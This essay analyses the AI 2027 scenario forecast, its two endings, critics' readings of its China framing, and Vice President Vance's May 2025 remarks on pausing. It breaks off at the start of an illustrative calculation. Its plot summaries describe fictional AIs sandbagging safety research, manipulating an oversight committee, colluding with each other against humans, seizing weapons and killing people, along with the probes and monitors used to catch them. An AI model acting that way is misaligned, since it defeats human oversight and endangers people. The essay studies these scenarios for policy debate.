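# How policymakers read the 2025 scenario forecasts of automated AI research and takeoff

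## What AI 2027 forecasts and how to tell what a reader took from it

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published on 3 April 2025. It describes, mostly month by month, how an American company hands more and more of its research to AI systems, until by the end of 2027 those systems far surpass people at every mental task. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. It is harder to establish what he and other officials took from it, because it contains both a warning about losing control of AI and a depiction of a close race with China.

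Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety and founded the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they chose a story partly because nobody had played the arrival of superhuman AI through to the end in a way the team found plausible. He also said that a story feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain on the scenario's front page that they ran about 25 role-play exercises and took comments from more than 100 people while drafting.

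### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI improves through two inputs, compute and algorithms. Compute is the processing power developers use to train and run models, and algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. Its feedback loop works through them, because better algorithms yield more capable AI, which finds the next improvements sooner. Better chips would also help, but factories need time to produce them, while a company can use a better algorithm almost at once.

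The authors express the strength of this loop as a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would take it a week and a half without AI. These are the values in the story:

| Date in the story | System or milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
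| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

The fictional company OpenBrain builds its models mainly to help with AI research. Agent-1 writes code quickly but does badly at long tasks. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but it is still weak at "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

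Agent-3 takes over coding altogether. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, and yet algorithmic progress only quadruples. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the story, explain why. They suppose that AI of this kind makes the writing of code about 100 times faster. Experiments still take time to run, and people still have to interpret the results and decide what to try next, so those steps now set the pace. (The supplement puts the multiplier at 5 where the story has 4.)

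OpenBrain therefore uses its new supply of coding labour to train the missing skills. By June 2027, most of its human researchers have nothing useful to add. In September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed. A shortage of compute for experiments limits their progress.

AI 2027 fits these steps into a year by forecasting that AI will speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long each step would take human researchers on their own, with no increase in computing power. Their most likely estimates were about four years to go from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 years for the next step, and 95 years for the last step, to superintelligence. They then ran a simulation that used the multipliers, which rise along the way, to shorten these times. Ninety-five years of human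 work would take about four and a half months at a multiplier of 250, and two and a half weeks at 2,000.

Those human-only estimates are very uncertain. The 80 per cent range for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Even if superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, the supplement's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, and its range extended past 2100. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. It also allows for limits to the feedback loop, because faster research exhausts a field sooner. At a multiplier of 100, a field that would have run out of discoveries after five to ten years of human research runs out after 18 to 36 days. A policymaker could accept that AI will speed up AI research and still doubt that the remaining steps would follow within a year.

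The danger in the story comes from how OpenBrain trains its models. The company writes down the rules and goals it wants a model to adopt, but training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions OpenBrain cannot tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers then find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese project is two months behind.

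At that point the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI, and AI takes over. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses to make its AI safer, and humans keep control.

### What the main terms mean

Officials use the terms in this debate loosely, so judging what they say requires clear definitions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches humans across most mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at essentially all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a stricter definition, in which the AI's lead over the best human professional in a field must be twice that person's lead over the median professional. Takeoff is the rapid rise in capability that follows when AI speeds up its own development.

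Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places it among the risks from malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The report is a review of the science with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

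Legislators sometimes use "loss of control" to mean something much milder. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions of the term and found no agreement on how bad the event must be or whether humans could recover from it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 extends the term to an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which might include a software agent that deletes the wrong files. A senator who warns of "loss of control" in that sense may not have anything like the race ending in mind.

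### The forecast dates, in 2025 and now

The title led many readers to focus on a single year, more than Lifland had expected. When drafting began in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he thought it was as likely as not to arrive. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a much earlier milestone, was 2030. The authors kept the dates in the plot partly because changing them would have required a lot of rewriting. They also still considered 2027 the most likely single year. A forecaster's median can be later than the most likely year if they see a small chance of arrival in each of many later years. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page to say so.

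Their forecasts then moved later, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's revised model of December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

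The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

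All the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In January 2026, an official who dismissed the scenario could point out that the authors themselves had moved to later dates. An official who dismisses it in December 2026 has to explain why they have since moved back.

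Other writers produced detailed scenarios in the same months. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a story in February 2025 in which an AI that automates research at a leading company takes over the world within about two years. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked until April 2025 on a set of contrasting AI futures based on 25 factors that could shape the technology's path. Vance's remark was about Kokotajlo's scenario, and no comparable statement by an official about Clymer's story or the Centre's scenarios is widely known.

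### Two messages and four ways to read them

The control warning in AI 2027 is that whoever rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it. The AI Futures Project plainly meant readers to take this from the scenario. It lists among the scenario's lessons that superintelligent systems might develop goals hostile to human interests, and that an international race will lead developers to cut corners on safety.

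The competition message is that the United States must reach advanced AI before China does. AI 2027 does not include this in its list of lessons, but a reader such as a defence hawk could easily infer it from the text. In the scenario, China steals an American model and stays only months behind, and its leaders discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. OpenBrain's executives hesitate to pause because doing so alone could hand China the lead, "and with it, control over the future". One of the listed lessons is that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage.

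One question separates the possible readings better than most: would you slow down if AI seemed to be getting out of control?

A reader who absorbed only the warning about losing control of AI would say yes without first asking what China was doing, because that reader would think an uncontrolled superintelligence is no safer if Americans build it.

A reader who took away only the competition message would answer no, because China would carry on. That reader may then treat the risk of AI escaping control as a risk of AI falling into foreign hands. In the story, for example, when American officials plan for the possibility of an AI going rogue, the intelligence agencies worry mainly that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary.

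A reader who took in both messages has a harder time choosing a policy. The natural answer is a conditional pause, in which the United States slows down only if its rivals verifiably do the same. An alternative is to build up a lead and use part of it for safety work. The two ideas are compatible, and some of the people most worried about losing control hold both. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about uncontrollable AI, predicts less concern for safety, fiercer competition and a more formidable China than the scenario does.

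The remaining kind of reader rejects the premise. Asked about slowing down, they say the situation will never come up, perhaps because they think AI is only a tool or that progress will level off. They have taken neither message, however carefully they read, but may still favour laws on job losses or fraud.

Officials who read the scenario differently can give the same short answer. One who fears China more than a rogue AI and one who thinks rogue AI is science fiction may both say "No", so their reasons are more informative than the answer itself. "Only if China does too" is even harder to interpret, because it may come from someone who wants an agreement or from someone who is certain there will never be one and finds the condition convenient. It helps to look at whether the official pursues the condition, for instance by asking how one country could check what another is running in its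 data centres.

### What counts as evidence of influence

The best evidence on record is an official's own statement that they have read the scenario. It establishes that the ideas reached them from this source, but not which ideas they kept. Determining that requires the rest of what they said, ideally including an answer to something like the question above.

A citation in a hearing, a letter or a speech is slightly weaker evidence of what a policymaker took from AI 2027. It shows that whoever prepared the text had AI 2027 at hand, but that may have been an aide, and politicians readily cite documents to support views they already hold.

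Using the scenario's ideas without naming it is much weaker evidence of its influence. An official who warns about AI that builds its own successors could have found the idea in many places, and similar wording cannot show which one. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that safety researchers had for years discussed automated AI research as the most important dangerous capability. Before the scenario appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Bengio and colleagues, writing expressly for policymakers, say that progress could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

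Actions that merely fit the scenario are the weakest evidence of what a policymaker took from it. The US government was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China when AI 2027 came out, so a later tightening may just continue the old policy. People who read the scenario in opposite ways can also support the same action. Someone who wants to win the race can support better security at AI companies because it protects the American lead, while someone who fears losing control can support it because keeping a rival from catching up leaves more time to stop and test a suspicious model.

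Timing and detail can strengthen a weak case that an official drew on AI 2027. Nothing an official said before 3 April 2025 can derive from the published text, but a change of position soon afterwards might. General alarm about China or runaway machines is common, but a reference to a committee pressing on despite signs of sabotage because a model was stolen would be much harder to trace to another source. An official's silence about the scenario is weak evidence either way, because the official may know it only through a staff briefing, or may not want to be seen quoting a story in which AI takes over.

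## The race and slowdown endings and the dispute over what they teach

The two endings of AI 2027 largely determine whether readers come away more afraid of AI or of China. In both, China keeps developing AI, and its AI is misaligned. The critic SE Gyges argues that a story with this plot teaches people to race, whatever its authors wanted. Defenders of the scenario reply that in the story, racing kills everyone.

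### The theft, and China's requests for a treaty

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent, its leading company, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary starts to nationalise AI research and to concentrate chips at a guarded site by the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His intelligence agencies want to steal one of OpenBrain's models. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model.

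In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies wait for Agent-2 and then steal it. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of about 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The American President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because the Chinese site is cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

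The stolen model keeps DeepCent within two months of OpenBrain in August 2027, but DeepCent's AI speeds up research only tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. American officials tighten chip export controls and ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Their diplomats also consider an arms control treaty that would let both countries halt research if anyone found evidence of an AI going rogue, but the government would rather extend its lead. China, which is losing, wants a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats do not produce one.

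### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain uses its older model, Agent-3, to test Agent-4. In September, the tests show that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them. Noise should make an AI worse at its work, so the result suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes that read an AI's internal activity also show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to. Safety researchers deliberately build misaligned models for practice and find that their methods can neither reliably detect such scheming nor train it away.

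None of this is proof, and the probes raise false alarms. The less worried staff argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm inside a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching. But Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity, a job OpenBrain gave it partly because it feared Chinese spies.

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind, and that America could slow down and keep its lead only by attacking the Chinese project or negotiating a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests continuing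 at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. The committee splits six to four, with the majority in favor of continuing in the race ending and of slowing down in the slowdown ending.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the majority keeps Agent-4 running. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

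In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 is very good at office politics. It makes sure the oversight committee sees reassuring evidence, and it offers the US government a decisive victory over China, whose leading AI company, DeepCent, has fallen three months behind. China's General Secretary fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and his own safety researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them.

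In 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, sees what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. It is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two AIs agree to help each other against humans. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments respond by giving their AIs control of new weapons and factories. The next year they make peace and replace both AIs with a joint successor, which they believe will look after both nations, but it inherits the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

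### The slowdown ending

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the committee first locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies from earlier weeks and catch them in contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but anyone reading its reasoning would notice a plot. It is also a weaker researcher, speeding up progress twentyfold compared with Agent-4's seventyfold. By January 2028 OpenBrain has used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned.

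As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead, and by December 2027 the two countries have AIs of similar ability. But the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times what DeepCent has.

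China expects to fall hopelessly behind, wants a mutual slowdown, and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss how to check that neither side is cheating. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, or devices sealed in with the chips could report what the chips are running. Engineers think the second method would work if each side could help design the other's devices. Neither government is convinced or wants to appear to be giving in, so they do nothing.

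DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same flaw as Agent-4. It cannot stop to investigate without falling further behind, so the Chinese leadership convinces itself that a quick fix will work, but the fix fails. In February 2028 the American President asks Safer-3 for advice and gets three options: do nothing and let China win, race hard, or make a deal. He decides to race. In April some safety researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain goes further with Safer-4, a superintelligence. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

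China's AI, DeepCent-2, then privately admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and does not care about China. The two AIs divide up the resources of outer space, while the public hears about a peace treaty. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and other countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the United States stays democratic, since ten to twenty executives and officials control the AIs.

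The slowdown is short. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

### What the authors say they intended

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they reached the race ending first, by writing the story one period at a time without aiming at any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same starting point. They add in a footnote that this second ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

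AI 2027's authors have tried to stop people from reading either ending as advice. They describe the scenario on its front page as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and write in the footnotes that they hope none of it happens. In a box at the end of the slowdown branch, they repeat the warning and concede that this ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align an AI. They do think slowing down was the better choice in the vote. They left their recommendations to later work and gave their answer to the problem of China in a later scenario, AI 2040.

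In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo said the team hoped people would draw lessons from AI 2027 but had not written it with any particular lesson in mind. The events in it remained the team's best guess even after Alexander rewrote it. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the guesses about politics were rough. The team asked think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy people in Washington what they expected, found that nobody knew, and picked whatever seemed most likely.

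The writers did not set out to promote a race, but their intent does not settle what readers learn from the story. People can come away from a forecast convinced of things its writers never meant to argue.

### Does rivalry with China drive the story?

Gyges argues that competition with China supplies most of the plot's drama, and that Alexander's thriller-like rewriting makes it more vivid than the safety material. Because only American AI ever turns out aligned, keeping AI safe and making sure America wins look like the same task. In Gyges's view, a reader who is not already worried about AI will conclude that what matters is who builds superintelligence first. Gyges's main example of such a reader is Vance, based on his May 2025 answer to a question about pausing.

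The claim about the plot can be checked against the text. The shares below come from a rough count of its 230 or so narrative paragraphs, excluding the explanatory boxes. Some paragraphs are counted in both columns.

| Part of the story | Paragraphs that mention China, its leaders or its AI | Paragraphs about an AI's own aims, or attempts to discover them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | about 20% | about 30% |
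| Race ending | about 20% | about 45% |
| Slowdown ending | about 25% | about 20% |

China does not take up most of the text anywhere. In the race ending, misalignment gets about twice as much space as China. Counting the boxes would widen the gap, because several explain alignment at length and only one, on the theft of Agent-2, is mainly about China. The slowdown ending fits Gyges's reading better. It gives slightly more space to China than to misalignment, and much of the rest is about Americans competing for control of the AIs.

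The space a story gives a subject is a crude measure of how much that subject drives the plot, and Gyges has a better case if we look at why events happen. China is repeatedly part of the reason people in the story give an AI more power. OpenBrain automates its research to beat both China and its American competitors. It puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity because it fears Chinese spies. The committee trusts Agent-5 because it promises victory, and the generals let it run their weapons because they believe China is doing the same.

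But these same steps also lead to humans losing control. The full race branch shows that fear of China made Americans easy to manipulate. A reader who remembers the stolen model, the ships around Taiwan and the two-month gap but forgets the ending could conclude the opposite.

### Why only American AI turns out aligned

Gyges is right that no Chinese AI in the story is ever aligned, but most of the American ones are not either. Agent-3, Agent-4, Agent-5 and Safer-1 are all misaligned, and OpenBrain succeeds with Safer-2 only after shutting down its best model and accepting a weaker one.

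DeepCent fails because it has fewer alignment experts, is short of chips, and can't stop without falling further behind. These reasons have little to do with its being Chinese. An American company in the same position would probably make the same mistake, and in the race ending OpenBrain makes it while ahead.

The position comes from a forecast about chips, which AI Futures Project explains in *Why America Wins*. In 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. Several companies share the American chips, but AI Futures Project expects China to pool most of its own. One Chinese national project would then have 10 per cent of the world's computing power, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. The group therefore puts China only three to six months behind. It also thinks China would be in a strong position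 if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

Parts of the same post lend Gyges some support. AI Futures Project writes that its greatest concern is misalignment and that it would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing. But it tells readers who care more about the race that nothing matters more than enforcing the chip sanctions, and that a few hundred million dollars would be enough to win decisively. A bigger lead could also leave time for safety work, as it does in the slowdown ending, but the post's appeal to hawks is about winning the race. Alexander made a similar appeal in a later essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which puts American computing power at ten times China's and growing. The essay may well persuade someone who would never accept a slowdown that meant America losing its lead, but it also starts from the premise that keeping the lead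 is what counts.

### Is safety the same as American victory?

The race ending is a clear counterexample to the idea that an American lead is enough to keep people safe. OpenBrain is ahead the whole time, and its lead over DeepCent grows from two months to three, but everyone still dies.

Neither ending shows a safe outcome without an American victory. China never aligns an AI, the two governments never manage a real pause, and no joint project succeeds. The only treaty they sign in either ending hides a bargain between their AIs. Readers therefore have one example of how things could go well, the slowdown ending, in which the President turns down a deal and succeeds with a strategy called "We win, they lose".

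This also weakens the main reply to Gyges, that racing leads to takeover. Racing leads to takeover with Agent-4, but with Safer-3 and Safer-4 it leads to cures for many diseases, an end to poverty and an American-led world. A hawk could reasonably conclude that the United States should stop for a few months to repair its AI, take over the computers of the trailing companies, and then race as hard as before. That policy takes misalignment more seriously than Gyges expects such readers to, but it is far from the careful international agreement that the authors say they want.

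Gyges also objects to the slowdown ending on safety grounds. If the safe course is only slightly slower than the one that leads to extinction, people may decide that listening to the safety team a little more often is enough. The authors would probably agree that it is not enough, since they concede that their assumptions are optimistic. But a busy reader is more likely to remember the happy ending than the caveat in the box below it.

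### Who brought the idea of a race?

The scenario's defenders also argue that AI 2027 directly answers the objection that China would carry on if America slowed down. On their reading, China would carry on, and slowing down would still be worth it. The story divides over an American vote, and China behaves in much the same way whichever way the vote goes. If China's refusal to stop were a good enough reason for America not to stop, the slowdown ending would be a disaster. Instead, America slows down alone, loses its lead for a couple of months, and survives.

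That is a fair account of the plot, but the plot depends on the forecast about chips. America recovers because it has five times as much computing power as China. Several reviewers thought the scenario underestimated China, and readers who agree with them have no reason to expect a recovery.

Second, officials in Washington were worried about losing to China long before anyone wrote the scenario. AI Futures Project notes that the United States began to bar the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling advanced chips to China in 2022. People who already see each new technology as a contest with China will read the scenario that way too, whatever its plot. Gyges thinks this makes the framing worse, because officials who have to choose between pausing and losing to China will refuse to pause every time. Someone who wanted to turn them against regulation would present the choice that way.

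The story offers a way out of that choice, though few people on either side of the dispute have emphasized it. China's government repeatedly asks for restraint. It wants an arms control treaty in August 2027, joins the calls for a pause in October, and then either offers concessions in November (in the race ending) or seeks a mutual slowdown in December (in the slowdown ending). It asks mainly because it is losing, although by November the General Secretary also fears misalignment. The United States turns down the treaty and the concessions, and in December mutual distrust prevents a deal. AI 2027 therefore gives little support to the claim that China would never agree to stop, the usual argument against a conditional pause, although the offers take up only a few sentences and all of them fail.

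### How the first reviewers read it

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that called for government oversight of advanced AI, published a summary of the scenario, *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), on the day the scenario came out. The summary does not mention China. It describes AI systems that improve too fast for people to follow and outgrow the measures meant to control them. It covers competition only briefly, saying that small advantages could grow into an insurmountable lead within a few months and that governments and companies must decide whether to pause, push ahead "to avoid ceding the lead", or use force against rivals. The center warns of a possible catastrophe within two years, but it does not ask for a pause. It asks for national security audits of the most advanced systems, data on cyber incidents and faster research into how AI reaches its answers.

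This shows that someone could retell the story almost entirely as a warning about control. It is weaker evidence of how an outsider would read the story, because Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, founded the group.

Max Harms, writing for MIRI, also read it as a warning and was annoyed that others had not. He thought coverage was burying the main point, that the authors see a strong chance of nearly everyone being dead within six years. He considers the race ending the only realistic one and calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope". A reader who agrees with him has to discount the American victory as well as the happy ending, which leaves only the story in which racing kills everyone.

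The reviewer of AI 2027 in *Inference Magazine* pays more attention to the arms race and finds it hard to believe. The reviewer doubts that a small lead in AI would grow into an enormous one, or that AI would necessarily give one country a decisive advantage over all others. The reviewer also argues that a real committee would not be "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China, because nuclear powers are terrified of anything that might undermine deterrence. If the reviewer is right, the scenario makes reckless behaviour by governments look more natural than it is. This would count in Gyges's favour, even though the reviewer, too, thinks the story is heading towards AI takeover.

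Other readers focused on who would win. In their round-up of reactions, Kokotajlo and colleagues promised a separate post defending their prediction that the United States would beat China, because so many people doubted it. Readers could doubt that prediction and still understand the warning about AI. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, for example, thought the authors had underestimated both China and the public's likely anger at AI that can hack on its own.

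Nearly all these reviewers already followed AI closely, so their reactions are limited evidence about Gyges's claim. Gyges accepts that people who already worry about AI safety will read AI 2027 as a safety warning. The disagreement is about readers from politics or defence who are already thinking about China.

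## Vice President Vance on whether the United States could pause, May 2025

Within seven weeks of AI 2027's publication, JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read it. The interviewer then asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. Readings of the scenario differ most on a question close to this one, and both Gyges and people who disagree with Gyges have used Vance's answer as evidence.

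### The exchange in Rome

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Vance at an American embassy in Rome on 19 May 2025, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. Vance had just met the pope. The podcast episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), lasts more than an hour and is mostly about religion, immigration and trade, with a few minutes on AI near the end.

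Douthat introduced the subject of AI through the pope, who chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who worked out a Catholic response to the industrial age. He asked Vance how likely AI was to transform the economy while the administration was in office, and how much he worried about the harm it might do. Douthat mentioned that his previous guest, Kokotajlo, had been predicting imminent doom, but said he was asking about the effects on culture, not an apocalypse.

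Vance was relaxed about AI's effect on the economy. He said people in the 1970s predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now, doing slightly different jobs. He thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. Douthat pointed out that Vance was predicting fairly slow change compared with other forecasts, and Vance agreed.

Vance worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said teenagers might get so used to chatbots designed to keep them talking that other people would seem disappointing. He also worried that AI might soon end cybersecurity, leaving no bank account safe, or disrupt communications from space. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he had not listened to the episode. He did not name the paper, but Axios' *First look* (2026) identifies it as AI 2027.

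Douthat said that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist. His last question about AI was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed "to be getting out of control in some way". He ruled out "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Before Vance could reply, Douthat brought up the arms race as a reason to doubt that the government could pause. He spoke as if Vance had already described an arms race, but in their conversation about AI Vance had talked about attacks on banks and communications and had not mentioned China.

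Vance replied, "I don't know". Part of the problem, he said, was that China might not pause if America did, and Americans might then be enslaved to "PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI influenced by the People's Republic of China.

Vance then said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", or at least not all of it, on the changes AI would bring. He said the Church was equipped to provide it, and that providing it was one of the most positive things Pope Leo could do for the world. Douthat moved on to another subject without asking what Vance would want to do if China did agree to pause.

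Vance's "I don't know" doesn't show whether he favored a pause, because Douthat asked whether the government was *capable* of pausing, not whether it should. Someone who wanted a pause but doubted that Washington could manage one might give that answer, and so might someone who thought a pause would be foolish but preferred not to say so. Vance's turn to China also reveals less than it seems to when quoted alone, because Douthat had just raised the arms race and Vance repeated Douthat's phrase.

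Very little in Vance's answer is specific to AI 2027. The outcome he described could happen only if China stayed in control of its AI, which it does in neither of the scenario's endings. The closest match is OpenBrain executives' fear of handing China the lead. His view of the economy is even further from the scenario. He had apparently read the forecast but did not accept its timetable, at least for jobs.

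His remarks about the pope are harder to interpret. He may have thought that governments in a race could not restrain themselves without outside help, or he may have been politely avoiding an awkward question. Either way, his remarks did not commit the administration to anything. According to Catholic News Agency (2025), Vance said in the same interview that taking orders from the Vatican on policy would violate the Constitution. In his view, Church teaching should inform a politician's judgment but not replace it.

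### What he had said in Paris

On 11 February 2025, seven weeks before the scenario appeared, Vance set out his views on AI in a speech to the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda* (Frazier, 2025) describes the speech as an unambiguous turn in American policy away from "AI safety". Vance promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide", a phrase that Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* cites as an example of Washington's growing talk of a race with China. WORLD's *An America First agenda for AI?* presents the speech as a bold bid to lead an AI arms race against China. Vance also criticised European leaders for regulating American technology companies too heavily.

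In Paris, Vance had already rejected the idea that AI would "inevitably automate away our labor force", and said it would make workers more productive and better paid. He also criticised AI executives for talking about replacing workers, according to The Daily Signal.

Vance held both views before AI 2027 was published on 3 April, so neither can have come from it. This weakens any claim that he learned from the scenario to think about AI as a race. It is also hard to tell whether reading the scenario changed his views, because a speech about American leadership does not show what he would have said about pausing. There is no well-known interview before April 2025 in which he was asked what he would do if AI seemed to be escaping control.

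### Failure or achievement?

Gyges thinks the exchange shows that AI 2027 failed. If it was meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, it had to convince them that a pause might avoid disaster. Gyges argues that Vance read a story in which racing leads to extinction and still saw a pause as something that might hurt America in its contest with China.

A commenter replying to Gyges on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, calls this uncharitable. The commenter says that officials in Washington have responded to each new technology for more than a decade by concluding that America must beat China, and that they usually think of AI as they think of drones, as a useful technology in which to keep a lead. The commenter therefore considers it a big accomplishment that the Vice President did not dismiss a pause out of hand, and finds his question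 about China reasonable, since anyone planning a pause would have to ask it.

The history supports the commenter's starting point. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Vance could easily have repeated his Paris speech and said that America would not slow down for anybody. A politician who says "I don't know" gives his opponents something to quote, so Vance had little reason to say it unless he found the question difficult.

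But the commenter's reply credits Vance with mentioning a pause as a conceivable response to AI escaping human control, when Douthat had raised both the pause and the loss of control in his question. Vance did not say he thought American companies might lose control of their AI. The commenter infers that he had some real understanding of that danger because he did not brush the question aside, but that is thin evidence.

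Gyges is right that the only disaster in Vance's answer was a Chinese one, but this does not mean the scenario had no effect on him. To show that, Gyges would need to know what Vance would have said had he not read it, and the Paris speech suggests he might have been more dismissive. The answer also does not show that the scenario's plot made Vance think of China, because he had been talking about American leadership in AI for months and Douthat had just reminded him of the arms race.

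A question about China also reveals much less about what a person thinks of the danger of AI than both sides assume.

### Why asking about China settles so little

A small calculation shows the problem. The numbers in it are an illustration, not an estimate of what Vance or anyone else believes.

Suppose American officials see signs that their most advanced AI is getting out of control, and must choose between racing on and pausing. Let the outcome be worth 1 if humans stay in control and the United States leads, *d* if humans stay in control but China leads, and 0 if humans lose control, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

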